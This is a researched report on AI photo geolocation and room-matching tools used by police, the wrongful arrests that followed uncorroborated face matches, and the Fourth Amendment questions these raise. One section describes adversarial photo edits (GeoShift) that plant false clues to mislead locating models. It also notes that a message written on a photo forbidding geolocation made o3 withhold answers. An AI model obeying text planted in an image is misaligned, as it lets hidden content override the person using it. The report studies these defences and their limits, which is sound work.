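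But developers can let a chatbot search the web with the picture itself, which is making the line between inference and retrieval less clear. In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) added this kind of search and other tools to OpenAI's o3 model. On 349 photos that they rated difficult, the share without an answer fell from 45.8 to 22.6 percent. The share placed in the right country rose from 35.5 to 40.1 percent, and in the right city from 9.7 to 11.7 percent.

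The system answered about 23 more photos in every hundred but got the right country for only about five more. Most of the additional answers were probably wrong, so answering more often doesn't necessarily make the tool better for an investigator. On photos of moderate difficulty, it was slightly less accurate than o3 alone, partly because pictures that merely looked similar could mislead it.

### Why the tests say little about rooms

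The October study used only outdoor photos, and the clues that made precise answers possible were mostly things found in streets. Signs featured in 69.2 percent of Gemini's explanations for photos it placed within a kilometre, small pieces of infrastructure in 65.7 percent and road features in 54.5 percent. For photos it could place only roughly, the most common clues were the general environment, plants and climate, which, like the street clues, are usually absent from a windowless bedroom.

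A photo of a room can still show clues to its location, such as a type of socket used only in certain countries or a local product on a shelf, and the view through a window can offer clues similar to those in an outdoor photo. The closest figure for interiors is the MIT study's 45 percent, which was for naming the city, not the address.

Zhang and colleagues also expected indoor photos to be harder to locate. Their system scored each photo out of 100 for how easy it was to locate, and subtracted ten points if the scene was indoors. They chose that deduction after observing how people locate photos, so it is an informed assumption rather than a measurement of how much worse models do indoors.

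No known published test measures how precisely a current chatbot can locate a private room. Luo and colleagues included some indoor public places but said collecting photos of private interiors would break privacy laws and ethical standards. That seems too strict, at least for consenting adults. Researchers could photograph their own homes, much as this team posed for its own selfies, and the results would be more relevant to Raven than another test on street photos.

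A chatbot shown a plain room with no window can probably suggest a country or region but only rarely find the address. This could change for homes whose photos are already online if chatbots get better at searching for pictures.

### Editing a photo to mislead a model

Removing one telltale object often fails to hide a photo's location, as with the Columbus storefront that Xu and colleagues edited out. Shi and colleagues tested a different defence, GeoShift, which plants false clues. An AI model first notes what should stay the same, such as the climate and vegetation, and chooses a distant place that would look similar. It then plans changes to a few small details so that they point to that place. The Gemini version changed about three details per photo.

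In one example, the photo showed a historic sailing ship in San Diego. The software changed the ship's name from Surprise to Endeavour, replaced the American flag with an Australian one, changed some text and added a faint watermark naming Sydney. The model used to locate the photo then gave Sydney as the location.

The table gives the share of photos that each model placed within a kilometre.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
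|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 25.71% | 16.95% |
| Edits planned by Qwen, a model run locally | 9.33% | 5.52% |
| Edits planned by Gemini | 3.81% | 2.48% |
| Edits planned by Gemini, with three guesses allowed | 9.02% | 5.14% |

When the revealing details were removed but no false clues were added, GPT-5-mini could still place 10.86 percent of photos within a kilometre of their true location, so the false clues account for much of the benefit. The Gemini edits cost about six cents and took 36 seconds per photo. However, the user had to send Google the original photo and its true location, which the edits are meant to hide. The Qwen version also used Google's software to make the edits.

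In 65 percent of the cases where the defence failed, the model rejected the false clues because they conflicted with the rest of the picture. In the other 35 percent, the picture contained something too distinctive to edit away.

Other teams have reported similar gains. Wu and colleagues combined edits with faint pixel noise, which cut the share of photos placed in the right city from 41.2 to 9.9 percent across 11 combinations of model and technique. Their method typically took more than eight minutes per photo. Xu and colleagues tested their editing software on DoxBench-style street photos, and GPT-5's accuracy at naming the city fell from 32.16 to 9.46 percent. The model still named the right state for 60.72 percent of the edited photos, so the edits did much more to hide the city than the state.

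A much simpler defence is to write a message on the photo forbidding anyone to geolocate it. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the share of photos for which o3 gave no location rose from 33 to 94 percent. This works only as long as models tend to follow the message, and someone could crop it out.

### Why edits may not stop a room match

None of these studies tested edited photos against software that had a stored picture of the same room. The edits would probably work less well against such software.

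A false street sign can fool a chatbot because the chatbot uses the sign to work out the location. Retrieval software takes the location from the label on a matching reference photo, so adding an Australian flag won't change the result if the software still recognises the fireplace and the window. A bedroom may also have no signs or flags to change, and changing the fireplace would spoil the picture for many of the people who wanted to share it.

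The defence is also meant to leave the photo looking almost the same. Shi and colleagues compared the edited photos with the originals using embeddings from CLIP, a widely used image model, and found an average similarity of 0.979. Image retrieval usually compares embeddings too, so an edit that barely changes them probably won't push the right room far down the list of matches. Raven may use different embeddings, so the exact figure may not apply to it.

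Some evidence points the other way. GeoCLIP works by comparing embeddings, and the edits and noise that Wu and colleagues used cut its accuracy from 12.1 to 5.0 percent. But it compares a photo with places in general and has no picture of the particular room. Shi and colleagues also told their models to ignore small clues and look for places with a similar overall appearance, which raised Gemini's accuracy on edited photos from 3.81 to 5.71 percent and slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's. That test didn't supply a photo of the right place either.

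Noise designed to disrupt embeddings might be more effective against room matching than a false sign would. But it would have to work on Raven's network, which outsiders can't examine, and keep working when Graylark updates the network.

Residents usually post more than one photo of their home, which creates another problem. Shi and colleagues warn that if the software makes each photo point to a different false location, someone can compare the photos and discard the clues that disagree. They suggest using one false location for the whole set. That wouldn't help with photos that are already online, and a tenant can't edit the landlord's listing.

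The person who shares a photo decides whether to edit it, and in the child abuse cases for which Miami-Dade bought GeoSpy, that person may be the abuser. A defence that reliably prevented room matching would protect people hiding from stalkers but also help offenders hide from the police.

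## What happened when police used face recognition as a lead

US police have used face recognition for years under rules that treat its results as investigative leads, so there is a record of how well officers follow such rules. Room matching has no comparable record yet.

Face recognition search works much like Raven. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software ranks stored photos, often police mug shots, by how closely the faces match. As with Raven, the software can return lookalikes even when the right match isn't in the collection. "You've got a search engine that is determined to give you a result," Brooke Lima, a Missouri public defender, told The Washington Post for *Arrested by AI* (2025).

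### Arrests without independent evidence

The Post identified 75 police departments that used face recognition. Forty of them shared records of cases in which it led to arrests, but 17 of those gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Fifteen of the other 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

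The two-thirds figure is a share of departments, not arrests, so a department that did this once counts the same as one that did it every week. The 23 departments also weren't a random sample, since they had kept detailed records and were willing to release them. But the practice was clearly not limited to one or two careless forces.

In Florence, Kentucky, the Post found four arrests based on uncorroborated matches. Such matches can be right, and one of the four people pleaded guilty to theft. The local prosecutor defended the officers, saying they had to be able to use "common sense and available methods".

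Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in Florence for cheque fraud after a face match. He showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges. He has since sued, and his complaint says the department's policy treated matches only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case in November, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the judge has not yet decided whether he is liable.

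Jason Killinger is suing over a similar arrest in Reno, Nevada. According to his complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the arresting officer testified in January 2026 that a face match required corroboration and that there was none in this case.

### Kimberlee Williams

In Maryland, detectives tried to confirm a match, but only by looking at the photos. The case began in December 2019, when someone started impersonating customers at bank branches in three counties and withdrawing thousands of dollars from their accounts.

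The bank's investigator sent a security camera image to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran the image through face recognition and sent back the name and photo of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, according to Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union, which represents her. Williams had never been to Maryland.

A letter from the ACLU (2026) to the police chief of Montgomery County, the first of the three, describes what happened next. In March 2020 the bank's investigator told a detective there that face recognition software had suggested Williams and that a comparison with her old arrest photos had identified her. The memo didn't include the name of the person who ran the search, the image used or the number of other candidates.

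In an email that April, the detective wrote that he was "unsure how" the bank had identified Williams and that he would need "a separate verification". The ACLU found no sign that anyone carried one out.

Instead, a second detective applied for charges. He didn't mention face recognition in the application and attributed the identification to the bank's investigator. He noted that Oklahoma police had arrested Williams in 2017 for writing bad cheques. He also wrote that he had compared the photos himself and confirmed that she was the person in the bank's images.

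In its memo to Anne Arundel County police, the bank did not mention the software. It told them only that the impostor "was recognized as Kimberlee Williams", a suspect in the earlier case. In its letter to the county's police chief, the ACLU (2026) says a detective copied this wording into her report, compared the photos "side by side" and concluded that they showed the same woman. The recognition and the earlier suspicion both came from the same search, but someone reading her report could easily have thought that a person had recognised Williams and that another police force had its own reasons to suspect her.

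On 23 June 2021 Williams went with her daughter to deliver food to a military base in Oklahoma. Guards checked her identity, found a Maryland warrant and detained her. She spent 23 days in an Oklahoma jail before an officer took her to Maryland. Montgomery County prosecutors dropped their case in October, but she was then held in a second Maryland jail until the other two counties dropped theirs in December. In all, she was in jail for about six months.

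This account comes from Williams's lawyers, but it relies heavily on the bank's memos and the detectives' emails and reports. Police could easily have checked the match against her Facebook posts, which placed her in Oklahoma at the time. Her bank and phone records would probably have placed her there too. One of the fraudulent cheques was payable to a name unconnected to the victims' accounts, and the detectives appear not to have investigated it.

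### Why looking again adds so little

The detectives' comparisons were not independent evidence, because the software had already picked Williams for her resemblance to the suspect. Suppose, for example, that one person in 10,000 looks enough like the woman in a blurred bank image to fool a detective.

If police find a suspect in some other way, such as through the name on a cheque, and she also looks like the woman in the image, the resemblance is strong evidence, because only one innocent person in 10,000 would look that similar. But a collection of 250,000 mug shots would contain about 25 such lookalikes, and a good search program would put them near the top of its list. All 25 would pass the detective's comparison, so passing it is very weak evidence against any one of them.

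Asking a witness to look at the photos can also fail to catch the software's mistakes. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to photo line-ups in which police showed a witness the software's candidate among people who looked less like the suspect. "Of course they're going to pick him," Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told the Post.

Lima's client, Christopher Gatlin, was either one of the seven or someone whose case was very similar. After two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis, a detective used face recognition to compare a blurred image of one attacker with more than 250,000 mug shots. A hood and surgical mask hid part of the attacker's face. The city's policy warned that face recognition results were "nonscientific" and shouldn't be the only basis for a decision. Gatlin was among the possible matches, so police put his photo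 in a line-up for the guard, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing.

The guard first leaned towards another man. A detective then encouraged him to imagine the men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin. That identification was the only evidence when police filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In 2024 a judge watched the body-camera footage and threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

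Training doesn't necessarily prevent misidentification. A trained image examiner for the state of Michigan picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of candidates as a man who had stolen watches. In a later deposition, she described his lips, cheeks and facial hair in detail. She had identified the wrong man, and Detroit police had arrested him partly because of her finding.

The order of a list can influence experts too. The Post cites a 2012 study by a neuroscientist at University College London, who found that fingerprint examiners were more likely to wrongly match a print near the top of the computer's list. Raven also gives investigators ranked lists, and an officer might well examine the first address less critically than the eighth.

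### What the known cases can and can't show

By January 2025 the Post knew of eight people whom US police had wrongfully arrested after a face match. Yu and Wessler counted 14 in April 2026, including Kimberlee Williams, and by June the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number at 15. Most of the known victims are Black. Federal tests in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as they misidentified white men, though the most accurate programs now show much smaller differences.

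These counts are incomplete and don't all cover the same kind of case. The Post's eight include Jason Vernau, who is not on the ACLU's April list, probably because the software identified him correctly. Miami police arrested Vernau in July 2024 for cashing a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. He was the man in the bank's video, but he had been cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque at the same branch on the same day. The bank had sent police the wrong clip. According to his lawyer, police never checked the time of the transaction, and he spent three days in jail.

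Osorio isn't on the April list either. Kimberlee Williams's arrest took almost five years to become widely known, so there may be many more recent arrests that the public hasn't heard about. People who plead guilty to avoid a long wait in jail may never appear on such a list.

The 15 known wrongful arrests aren't enough to calculate an error rate. That would require the total number of wrongful arrests, including unknown ones, and the number of arrests that followed a match. Most departments don't have to report that they use face recognition, and few keep records of its use. The known cases therefore can't show that the problem is tiny or that most matches are wrong.

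### Miami's figures and the police case

The Miami Police Department, a separate agency from the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office, which bought GeoSpy, has given unusually detailed figures. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*, summarising an earlier Post investigation, reports that the department ran 2,500 face searches over four years, in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions.

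That is about one arrest for every 13 searches. The software may have contributed little to some of those arrests. An arrest without a conviction doesn't mean police had the wrong person, since some cases may still have been in progress. But the 50 convictions are strong evidence that face recognition has some use.

Only 7 percent of the 186 people arrested, or about 13, were told about the face search. Defendants who don't know about a search can't ask about the image quality or the other candidates, which makes mistakes harder to discover. An assistant chief said the department was changing its policy to require disclosure in every case.

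The sheriff's office bought extra GeoSpy searches for its pilot, 60 times the number of face searches the city's police ran in four years. If it used even a small share of them, its officers could have far more results to check.

Police also point to cases in which face recognition worked well as a lead. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, federal investigators used it alongside phone location data, social media posts and other evidence, and the investigation produced more than 1,200 convictions. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet also allows uses that don't involve accusing anyone, such as identifying missing people, crime victims and the dead.

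Police also cite the accuracy of face recognition software, which the Post reports is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos. But Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University says no independent test has measured how well it works in ordinary police use, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

In 2024, Captain Nicholas Picerno of the Montgomery police in Maryland defended using face recognition as a lead. "It's not DNA or fingerprints," he said, adding that officers weren't making arrests based "solely" on face recognition. His department is one of the three that sought Williams's arrest. It had no face recognition policy at the time and has one now, so her case doesn't prove him wrong about current practice. But not relying "solely" on face recognition is a weak safeguard, because the detectives in her case could have said the same, having also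 looked at the photos.

### Detroit's second set of rules

Detroit has tried both a general warning and a stricter rule. Its 2019 policy limited face recognition to violent crimes and home invasions, and allowed a match to be used as a lead but not as the sole basis for an arrest. In 2023 its officers still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking after a false match. They had shown her photo to a witness, who picked her out, so they could believe they had more than a match.

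Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed that its officers could no longer request an arrest warrant based on a face match and a line-up without independent evidence. An Indiana law forbids police from holding a line-up for a suspect found through face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person.

The ACLU has asked Maryland's police to adopt rules modelled on Detroit's. Its version would state explicitly that an officer's own comparison of the photos doesn't count as independent evidence either, a rule that would have applied to Kimberlee Williams's case.

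Detroit police ran 136 face recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The settlement probably explains much of this drop, though the number was already falling before it. Woodruff's lawsuit may also have made officers more cautious, and they may have seen less point in face searches once they knew they would have to find other evidence anyway.

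Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. Nine searches are too few to show how well the software works, and the figures don't show whether any crimes went unsolved because officers searched less. But they suggest that a rule defining what counts as corroboration changes behaviour more than a warning that corroboration is necessary. Miami-Dade's staff were reportedly told to corroborate GeoSpy's leads through standard methods, which sounds more like Detroit's 2019 policy than its 2024 one.

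### Rooms are not faces

In some ways a wrong address should be easier to catch than a wrong face match. Police came for Gatlin eight months after the attack, and he had no way to prove where he had been that morning. A building is usually still there months later, so an officer can look at its windows from the street, read the property records or ask a landlord whether the kitchen ever had green tiles. Police also have to connect somebody to the address before they can arrest anyone.

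These checks are useful only if a similar-looking home would fail them. Property records showing a two-bedroom flat with a fireplace would fit thousands of homes, and in a block of identical flats, the neighbouring flats would pass almost any check of the layout. Better evidence would be a link that doesn't depend on how the room looks, such as an internet account registered at the address or records placing the suspect there before the search identified it.

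An officer's comparison of the two photos would be weak evidence, as in Maryland, because the software would have chosen the stored room for its resemblance. Rooms may have more small details to compare than a blurred face does, and a distinctive crack in a tile could be very persuasive. But two different homes could have the same mass-produced sofa under a similar window, and that could persuade an officer too. GeoSpy's article about the fugitive shows its match as two pictures side by side, the same kind of comparison that misled the detective in Anne Arundel County.

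Even a correct match can lead police to the wrong person, as Vernau's did, for example if a holiday rental has new guests.

False face matches have sometimes affected people other than the person matched. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) describes how US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four young children. A face match had linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. If a room match led police to search the wrong home, everyone living there could go through something similar, even though the software had never identified any of them.

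Cleveland police relied on a face recognition match when they got a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home, but did not tell the judge, according to ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio Files Amicus Brief Raising Concerns About Use Facial Recognition Technology*. They found evidence there, and prosecutors charged him with murder. The trial judge later threw out the evidence, comparing the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. Prosecutors appealed. If Tolbert is guilty, the missing corroboration could keep evidence against a murderer out of court.

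Errors in room matching could affect some people more than others, though the racial differences in face recognition wouldn't carry over directly to photos of rooms. Tenants in large blocks of similar flats seem especially at risk of a false match, because their homes have the most lookalikes.

Wrong matches may also be harder to count with rooms than with faces. A wrongful arrest creates a court file, involves a defence lawyer and sometimes leads to a lawsuit. If an officer knocks on the wrong door, asks a few questions and leaves, the residents may never find out that software led the officer there.

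## The Fourth Amendment and a home found from a photo

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. If running a photo through Raven counts as a search, police normally need a warrant first. They usually also need a warrant to enter the home Raven finds, and a judge has to decide whether the match is enough to justify one.

No court appears to have ruled on either point for an AI tool that locates photos. The closest known decision, from 2014, concerns a photo that still contained its GPS coordinates.

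### What counts as a search

Early Fourth Amendment cases depended on whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property. *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 wiretap case, added a privacy test, under which police also conduct a search when they intrude on something a person tries to keep private, if society regards that expectation of privacy as reasonable.

The Supreme Court applied this test to the inside of a home in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Police had used a thermal imager to measure the heat coming from a house. The Court held that this was a search even though the device was unlikely to detect anything intimate. It compared the scan to an officer opening a front door slightly and seeing only the rug.

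The Court also treated the home differently in two cases about radio beepers. In 1983 it held that using a beeper to follow a car on public roads was not a search. A year later it held that monitoring a beeper inside a private home was a search, because the beeper could show whether an object or a person was there at a particular time.

The third-party doctrine weakens these protections when a company holds the information. In the 1970s the Court held that people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank's records or in the phone numbers they dialled, because they had voluntarily given that information to a business.

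*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for phone location records. Police had obtained seven days of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court ruled that this was a search even though phone companies held the data, partly because the records revealed so much about a person's life and people can hardly avoid creating them.

The U.S. Supreme Court extended the exception to much shorter records in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. A man had robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, and police had no suspect. They got a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to supply data on phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users. Police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google named those three, including Okello Chatrie.

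The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to share it with Google. Six of the nine justices held that police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the Fourth Amendment covers brief intrusions as well as long ones, and that people don't give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on a phone. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

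### The argument that running a photo is not a search

Prosecutors could argue that Raven uses only pictures police are free to look at. An officer who lawfully has the query photo can study it or show it to an architect, and anyone could see the listing photos while the home was on the market. In *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, companies handed over records of their customers' movements, but Graylark's collection, as far as outsiders know, shows streets and rooms without recording who was in them.

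*United States v. Post* (Costa, 2014) also favours the police. A federal judge in Texas considered a child abuse image from a website reachable only through Tor, a browser that hides its users' internet addresses. The picture showed part of a white leather couch but gave no other hint of where the house was. Agents used free software to read the coordinates in the photo's metadata. Donald Post, who had taken the picture, argued that he still had a right to privacy in the metadata because he hadn't known he was releasing it.

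Judge Costa ruled that Post had given up his privacy in the whole file when he uploaded it. He compared Post to a criminal who left clothing at a crime scene in 1981 without knowing that laboratories would one day analyse the DNA on it. That comparison may fit Raven even better than it fits metadata. A person who posts a picture of a bedroom may not know that software can recognise the window, and police identify the room the same way they identify DNA, by comparing it with a stored sample.

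Defendants have tried to use *Carpenter* to get around this reasoning. In *People v Sime*, a 2018 New York case, the defence argued that *Carpenter* gave people a right to privacy in the metadata of photos they had posted publicly, but the court disagreed.

### The argument that it is a search

Defence lawyers could reply that a room match reveals someone's presence in a home, which is what made the beeper tracking in the 1984 case a search. In *Chatrie*, even the government accepted that tracking someone into a private residence would "probably" be a search, but said this didn't matter because Chatrie hadn't gone home. Kagan answered that whether something is a search can't depend on what it finds, since officers don't know the result in advance. Officers using Raven may expect it to find a home, because they can see that the photo shows a bedroom.

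However, a match doesn't show who was in the room or when, whereas Google's records included a timestamped location about every two minutes.

*Kyllo* is hard to apply to Raven because the police in that case knew which house they were interested in and used a device to learn about the inside. Police using Raven already know what the inside looks like, because the resident revealed it, and want to know which house it is. A court could say that *Kyllo* protects only the interior, or that the link between a private room and its address deserves the same protection.

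*Kyllo* also concerned technology that the general public didn't use. That helps a defendant in a Raven case, because Graylark sells the tool only to vetted customers. The argument would help less if police had asked an ordinary chatbot to guess the city.

The defence's best argument may be about what people expect. Before such tools existed, no police force could have compared one bedroom with the interiors of a million homes. The reasoning in both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* was that new technology shouldn't take away privacy that people could previously count on. Someone who posts a picture from their sofa wants others to see the sofa, and may have deliberately left out the address. A judge could also distinguish *Post*, because the file that Post published contained the coordinates, whereas Raven has to add information from another source.

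Paul, Weiss, a law firm that advises technology companies, thinks defendants may try to extend *Chatrie* to face recognition, a tool similar to Raven. State courts have disagreed about whether police need a warrant to request the names of everyone who searched for certain words online. Colorado's Supreme Court held in 2023 that they do, and Pennsylvania's held in 2025 that they don't.

*Chatrie v. United States*, a guide from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), goes further and suggests that the *Chatrie* decision could protect people from searches of all the images in a company's cloud storage, and perhaps limit the data that police get from commercial brokers. NACDL helped litigate the case for the defence, so it has reason to read the decision broadly. Raven's listing photos also differ from most images in cloud storage because somebody published them to attract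 buyers or tenants.

The police probably have the stronger argument currently if the photo was posted publicly. *Chatrie* protects records that users reasonably think of as their own, and a published selfie matched with an estate agent's picture doesn't fit that description well. But five justices joined an opinion that could support the opposite view, and none of them had a tool like Raven in mind.

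### How police got the photo

The legal position depends heavily on where the query photo came from. If someone posted it publicly, the police don't need a warrant to see it, and *Post* suggests they don't need one to analyse it either.

Some earlier rulings about social media may no longer be reliable, though. *D.D.C.: No REP in Facebook posting tracking information* describes a federal decision that a user had no reasonable expectation of privacy in location data created by posting on Facebook, because users choose to post, while phones contact their networks automatically. *Chatrie* rejected a very similar distinction. That may not change the result for the visible content of a public post, since the user wanted other people to see it.

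If someone sent the photo privately to a friend, the friend can probably give it to the police. The Supreme Court has long held that people take the risk that the person they are talking to will repeat what they say. But police would probably need a warrant to get the same photo from the sender's cloud account, because *Chatrie* lists photographs among the private materials that people expect the government not to see. That remark wasn't essential to the decision, which was about location data, so lower courts could give it less weight.

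A photo on a phone that police seize during an arrest has the clearest protection. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously required a warrant to search such phones (Luckett, 2025, *University of Cincinnati Law Review*). If police searched the phone without one, a judge could throw out both the photo and the address Raven found from it.

Even if police have a warrant for the phone, it may not cover a Raven search. A warrant has to describe what officers may look for, and one that allows them to look for messages about a drug sale might not justify running every holiday photo in the gallery through Raven. Miami-Dade's allowance of 150,000 searches would be large enough for searches on that scale. Prosecutors could argue that once officers have lawfully seen a photo, working out where it was taken is ordinary detective work.

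A person who objects must also have had their own privacy invaded. If police use a suspect's photo to locate a friend's flat, the suspect may be unable to object, since the Court has generally refused to recognise an expectation of privacy in someone else's home. The friend has a stronger privacy interest but may never be charged, and so may never get to ask a judge to exclude the evidence.

Justice Neil Gorsuch would focus on property instead. He agreed only with the result in *Chatrie*, arguing that location data was among the user's own "effects", which the Fourth Amendment mentions by name, even when Google stored it. On this approach, a suspect might have a claim over a photo on their phone but not over a landlord's picture of the same room.

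In an emergency, these Fourth Amendment questions might not delay the police. *Chatrie* left in place the rule that officers can search without a warrant when the need is urgent enough. A photo of a kidnapped child in an unknown room would be a strong example.

### What a judge needs before granting a warrant

Entering the home is a search, even if running the photo through Raven isn't. To get a warrant, police must show probable cause, which here means a fair probability that the place they want to search contains evidence of a crime. This is less proof than a conviction requires, and courts have refused to express it as a percentage.

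The police must connect the crime, the evidence and the home. *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025), an Ohio appeal ruling, lists the age of the information among the things a judge should consider. A room match may be weak on this point, because the room may look the same years after the suspect has moved out.

The warrant must also describe the place precisely. If 40 flats have the same kitchen, a match on that kitchen wouldn't justify searching all 40. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, made a related complaint that judges reviewing geofence warrants often found only that a crime had probably happened at a certain place and time, without finding a reason to search each person whose data the police would get.

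### What the judge should hear about the match

The case of Qeyeon Tolbert, a murder suspect in Cleveland, shows how a warrant application can omit the face recognition software police used to find a suspect. According to Calabrese, street cameras had recorded the shooting and the gunman heading towards an apartment building. Six days later, detectives saw a man with a similar build and clothes walk from the building to a shop. They sent the shop's video to a regional intelligence centre, which used Clearview AI's software to identify him as Tolbert.

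In the application, the detective wrote that police had "received an identification" through the centre. Under a disclaimer in the centre's report, the results were investigative leads that investigators had to verify independently and could not use in court filings. The detective did not mention the disclaimer or face recognition in the application. The ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* adds that the search returned eight photos, only two of which showed Tolbert.

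A defendant who thinks an officer misled the judge can ask for a hearing under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision. If the officer knowingly or recklessly included something false, the court ignores it and decides whether the rest of the application would have justified the warrant. An omission can count as a false statement if the officer meant to mislead the judge or recklessly risked doing so. The defendant must also show that the missing information would have defeated probable cause.

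The trial judge in Tolbert's case threw out the evidence without deciding whether the application was misleading. In September 2025 the appeals court reversed the order for that reason and sent the case back, but it didn't approve the warrant. By April 2026 prosecutors were appealing again, so the trial judge had probably ruled for Tolbert a second time. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026) summarises a brief in which civil liberties and defence groups accuse the detective of removing every mention of the technology. No decision on the second appeal has been found.

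Tolbert may still lose, because even without the face match, the application described a man using the building's front entrance who looked like the gunman. An application based on a Raven match alone would have no evidence left if a court struck out the match.

To avoid this problem, an officer should tell the judge that software proposed the address and that the result is a lead. The judge also needs to know where the home ranked on the list, how similar the other candidates looked and how old the listing photo is. If the officer gives a similarity score, they should explain that the score isn't the probability that the address is right. If they don't know the tool's error rate or coverage, they should say so. Writing only that "investigators identified the apartment from a photo" would hide all of this from the judge.

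### One application, with and without corroboration

Suppose a burglar steals an engraved watch on Monday. On Wednesday an anonymous social media account posts a picture of the watch on a bedroom windowsill, and the owner recognises it. A detective runs the picture through a room-matching tool, which returns one flat, based on a 2021 rental listing. The next day the detective asks for a warrant to search the flat and offers no other evidence.

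The photo proves that somebody had the watch and that the picture is recent. To estimate the chance that the watch is in the flat, assume that 62 percent of the tool's matches are right, as in the earlier invented example in which half the photos came from outside the county. If the match is right, suppose there is a 70 percent chance that whoever has the watch lives in the flat and wasn't just visiting. If so, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the watch is still there. The overall chance is then:

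0.62 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.26

So the watch would be in the flat about one time in four. Some judges might call that a fair probability, given how flexible the standard is. But the detective doesn't know any of these figures, and a judge who learned that nobody had measured the tool's error rate would have good reason to refuse a warrant. The detective's own statement that the two windows look alike would add little, since the software chose the flat for that reason.

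Now suppose the detective first uses a court order to get the account's registration details, which lead to a named man. State records list the flat as his address, and the building manager confirms that he still lives there. None of this evidence came from the match, so if the tool had picked the wrong home out of a million, the account's owner would be very unlikely to live in that flat.

The first two figures are now close to 100 percent, so the chance of finding the watch is close to 60 percent. This application is much stronger, even though the software's accuracy hasn't changed.

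The account records led to the same flat, so they might have been enough without the tool. But the man could have photographed the watch somewhere else, and the tool's match supports the records by making that less likely.

The agents in *Post* dealt with an uncertain location differently, by knocking on doors. Their coordinates first led them to the wrong house, where the residents didn't have the couch in the photo but mentioned a registered sex offender nearby. Post lived about 100 feet away, within the phone's margin of error, and let the agents in. They saw a matching couch, and he confessed.

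Agents don't need a warrant if the resident agrees to let them in. The neighbours in *Post* apparently suffered nothing worse than an unpleasant conversation, but relying on consent also lets police act on a poor match without a judge seeing it.

### When police may use the evidence anyway

Under the good-faith exception, prosecutors can usually use evidence that police obtained by reasonably relying on a judge's warrant, even if a court later finds the warrant defective. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the exception will almost certainly apply to Chatrie. His victory in the Supreme Court may therefore not shorten his sentence, which is 141 months according to Defender Services Office's *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026).

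The exception doesn't protect an officer who knowingly or recklessly misled the judge, or one who relied on an application with almost no supporting facts. A detective who offers only a Raven match and presents it as a firm identification could lose protection on both grounds. An officer who explained the match honestly and corroborated it would probably be protected, even if an appeals court later disagreed with the judge.

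The outcome is less clear if a court decides that running the photo itself required a warrant. An officer who never asked for a warrant couldn't claim to have relied on one. Prosecutors could still point out that the Supreme Court reserves excluding evidence for deliberate and culpable violations, and that no court had told police they needed a warrant for this.

### What the defence gets to see

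Police who treat a match as a lead may never mention it at trial. In Tolbert's case, prosecutors said they wouldn't present face recognition evidence to a jury, so the court saw no need for a hearing on whether the technology was scientifically reliable. A room match could likewise go without a reliability hearing, even if all the later evidence depended on it.

The defence may still have a right to know about it. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant and could affect the outcome. A list of other homes that matched the photo almost as well might qualify, especially if the prosecution uses the room to link the defendant to the crime.

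Courts have disagreed about similar lists of faces. In *Lynch v. State*, a Florida defendant asked for the other photos that a face recognition program had returned. The appeals court refused, because he couldn't show that those people resembled him or that the photos would have changed the result, according to Biometric Update's *Florida legislators schooled in biometrics as appeal court rejects other matches*. Defendants can't easily show that photos look similar without seeing them, and those in Miami-Dade could face the same difficulty with a list of rooms.

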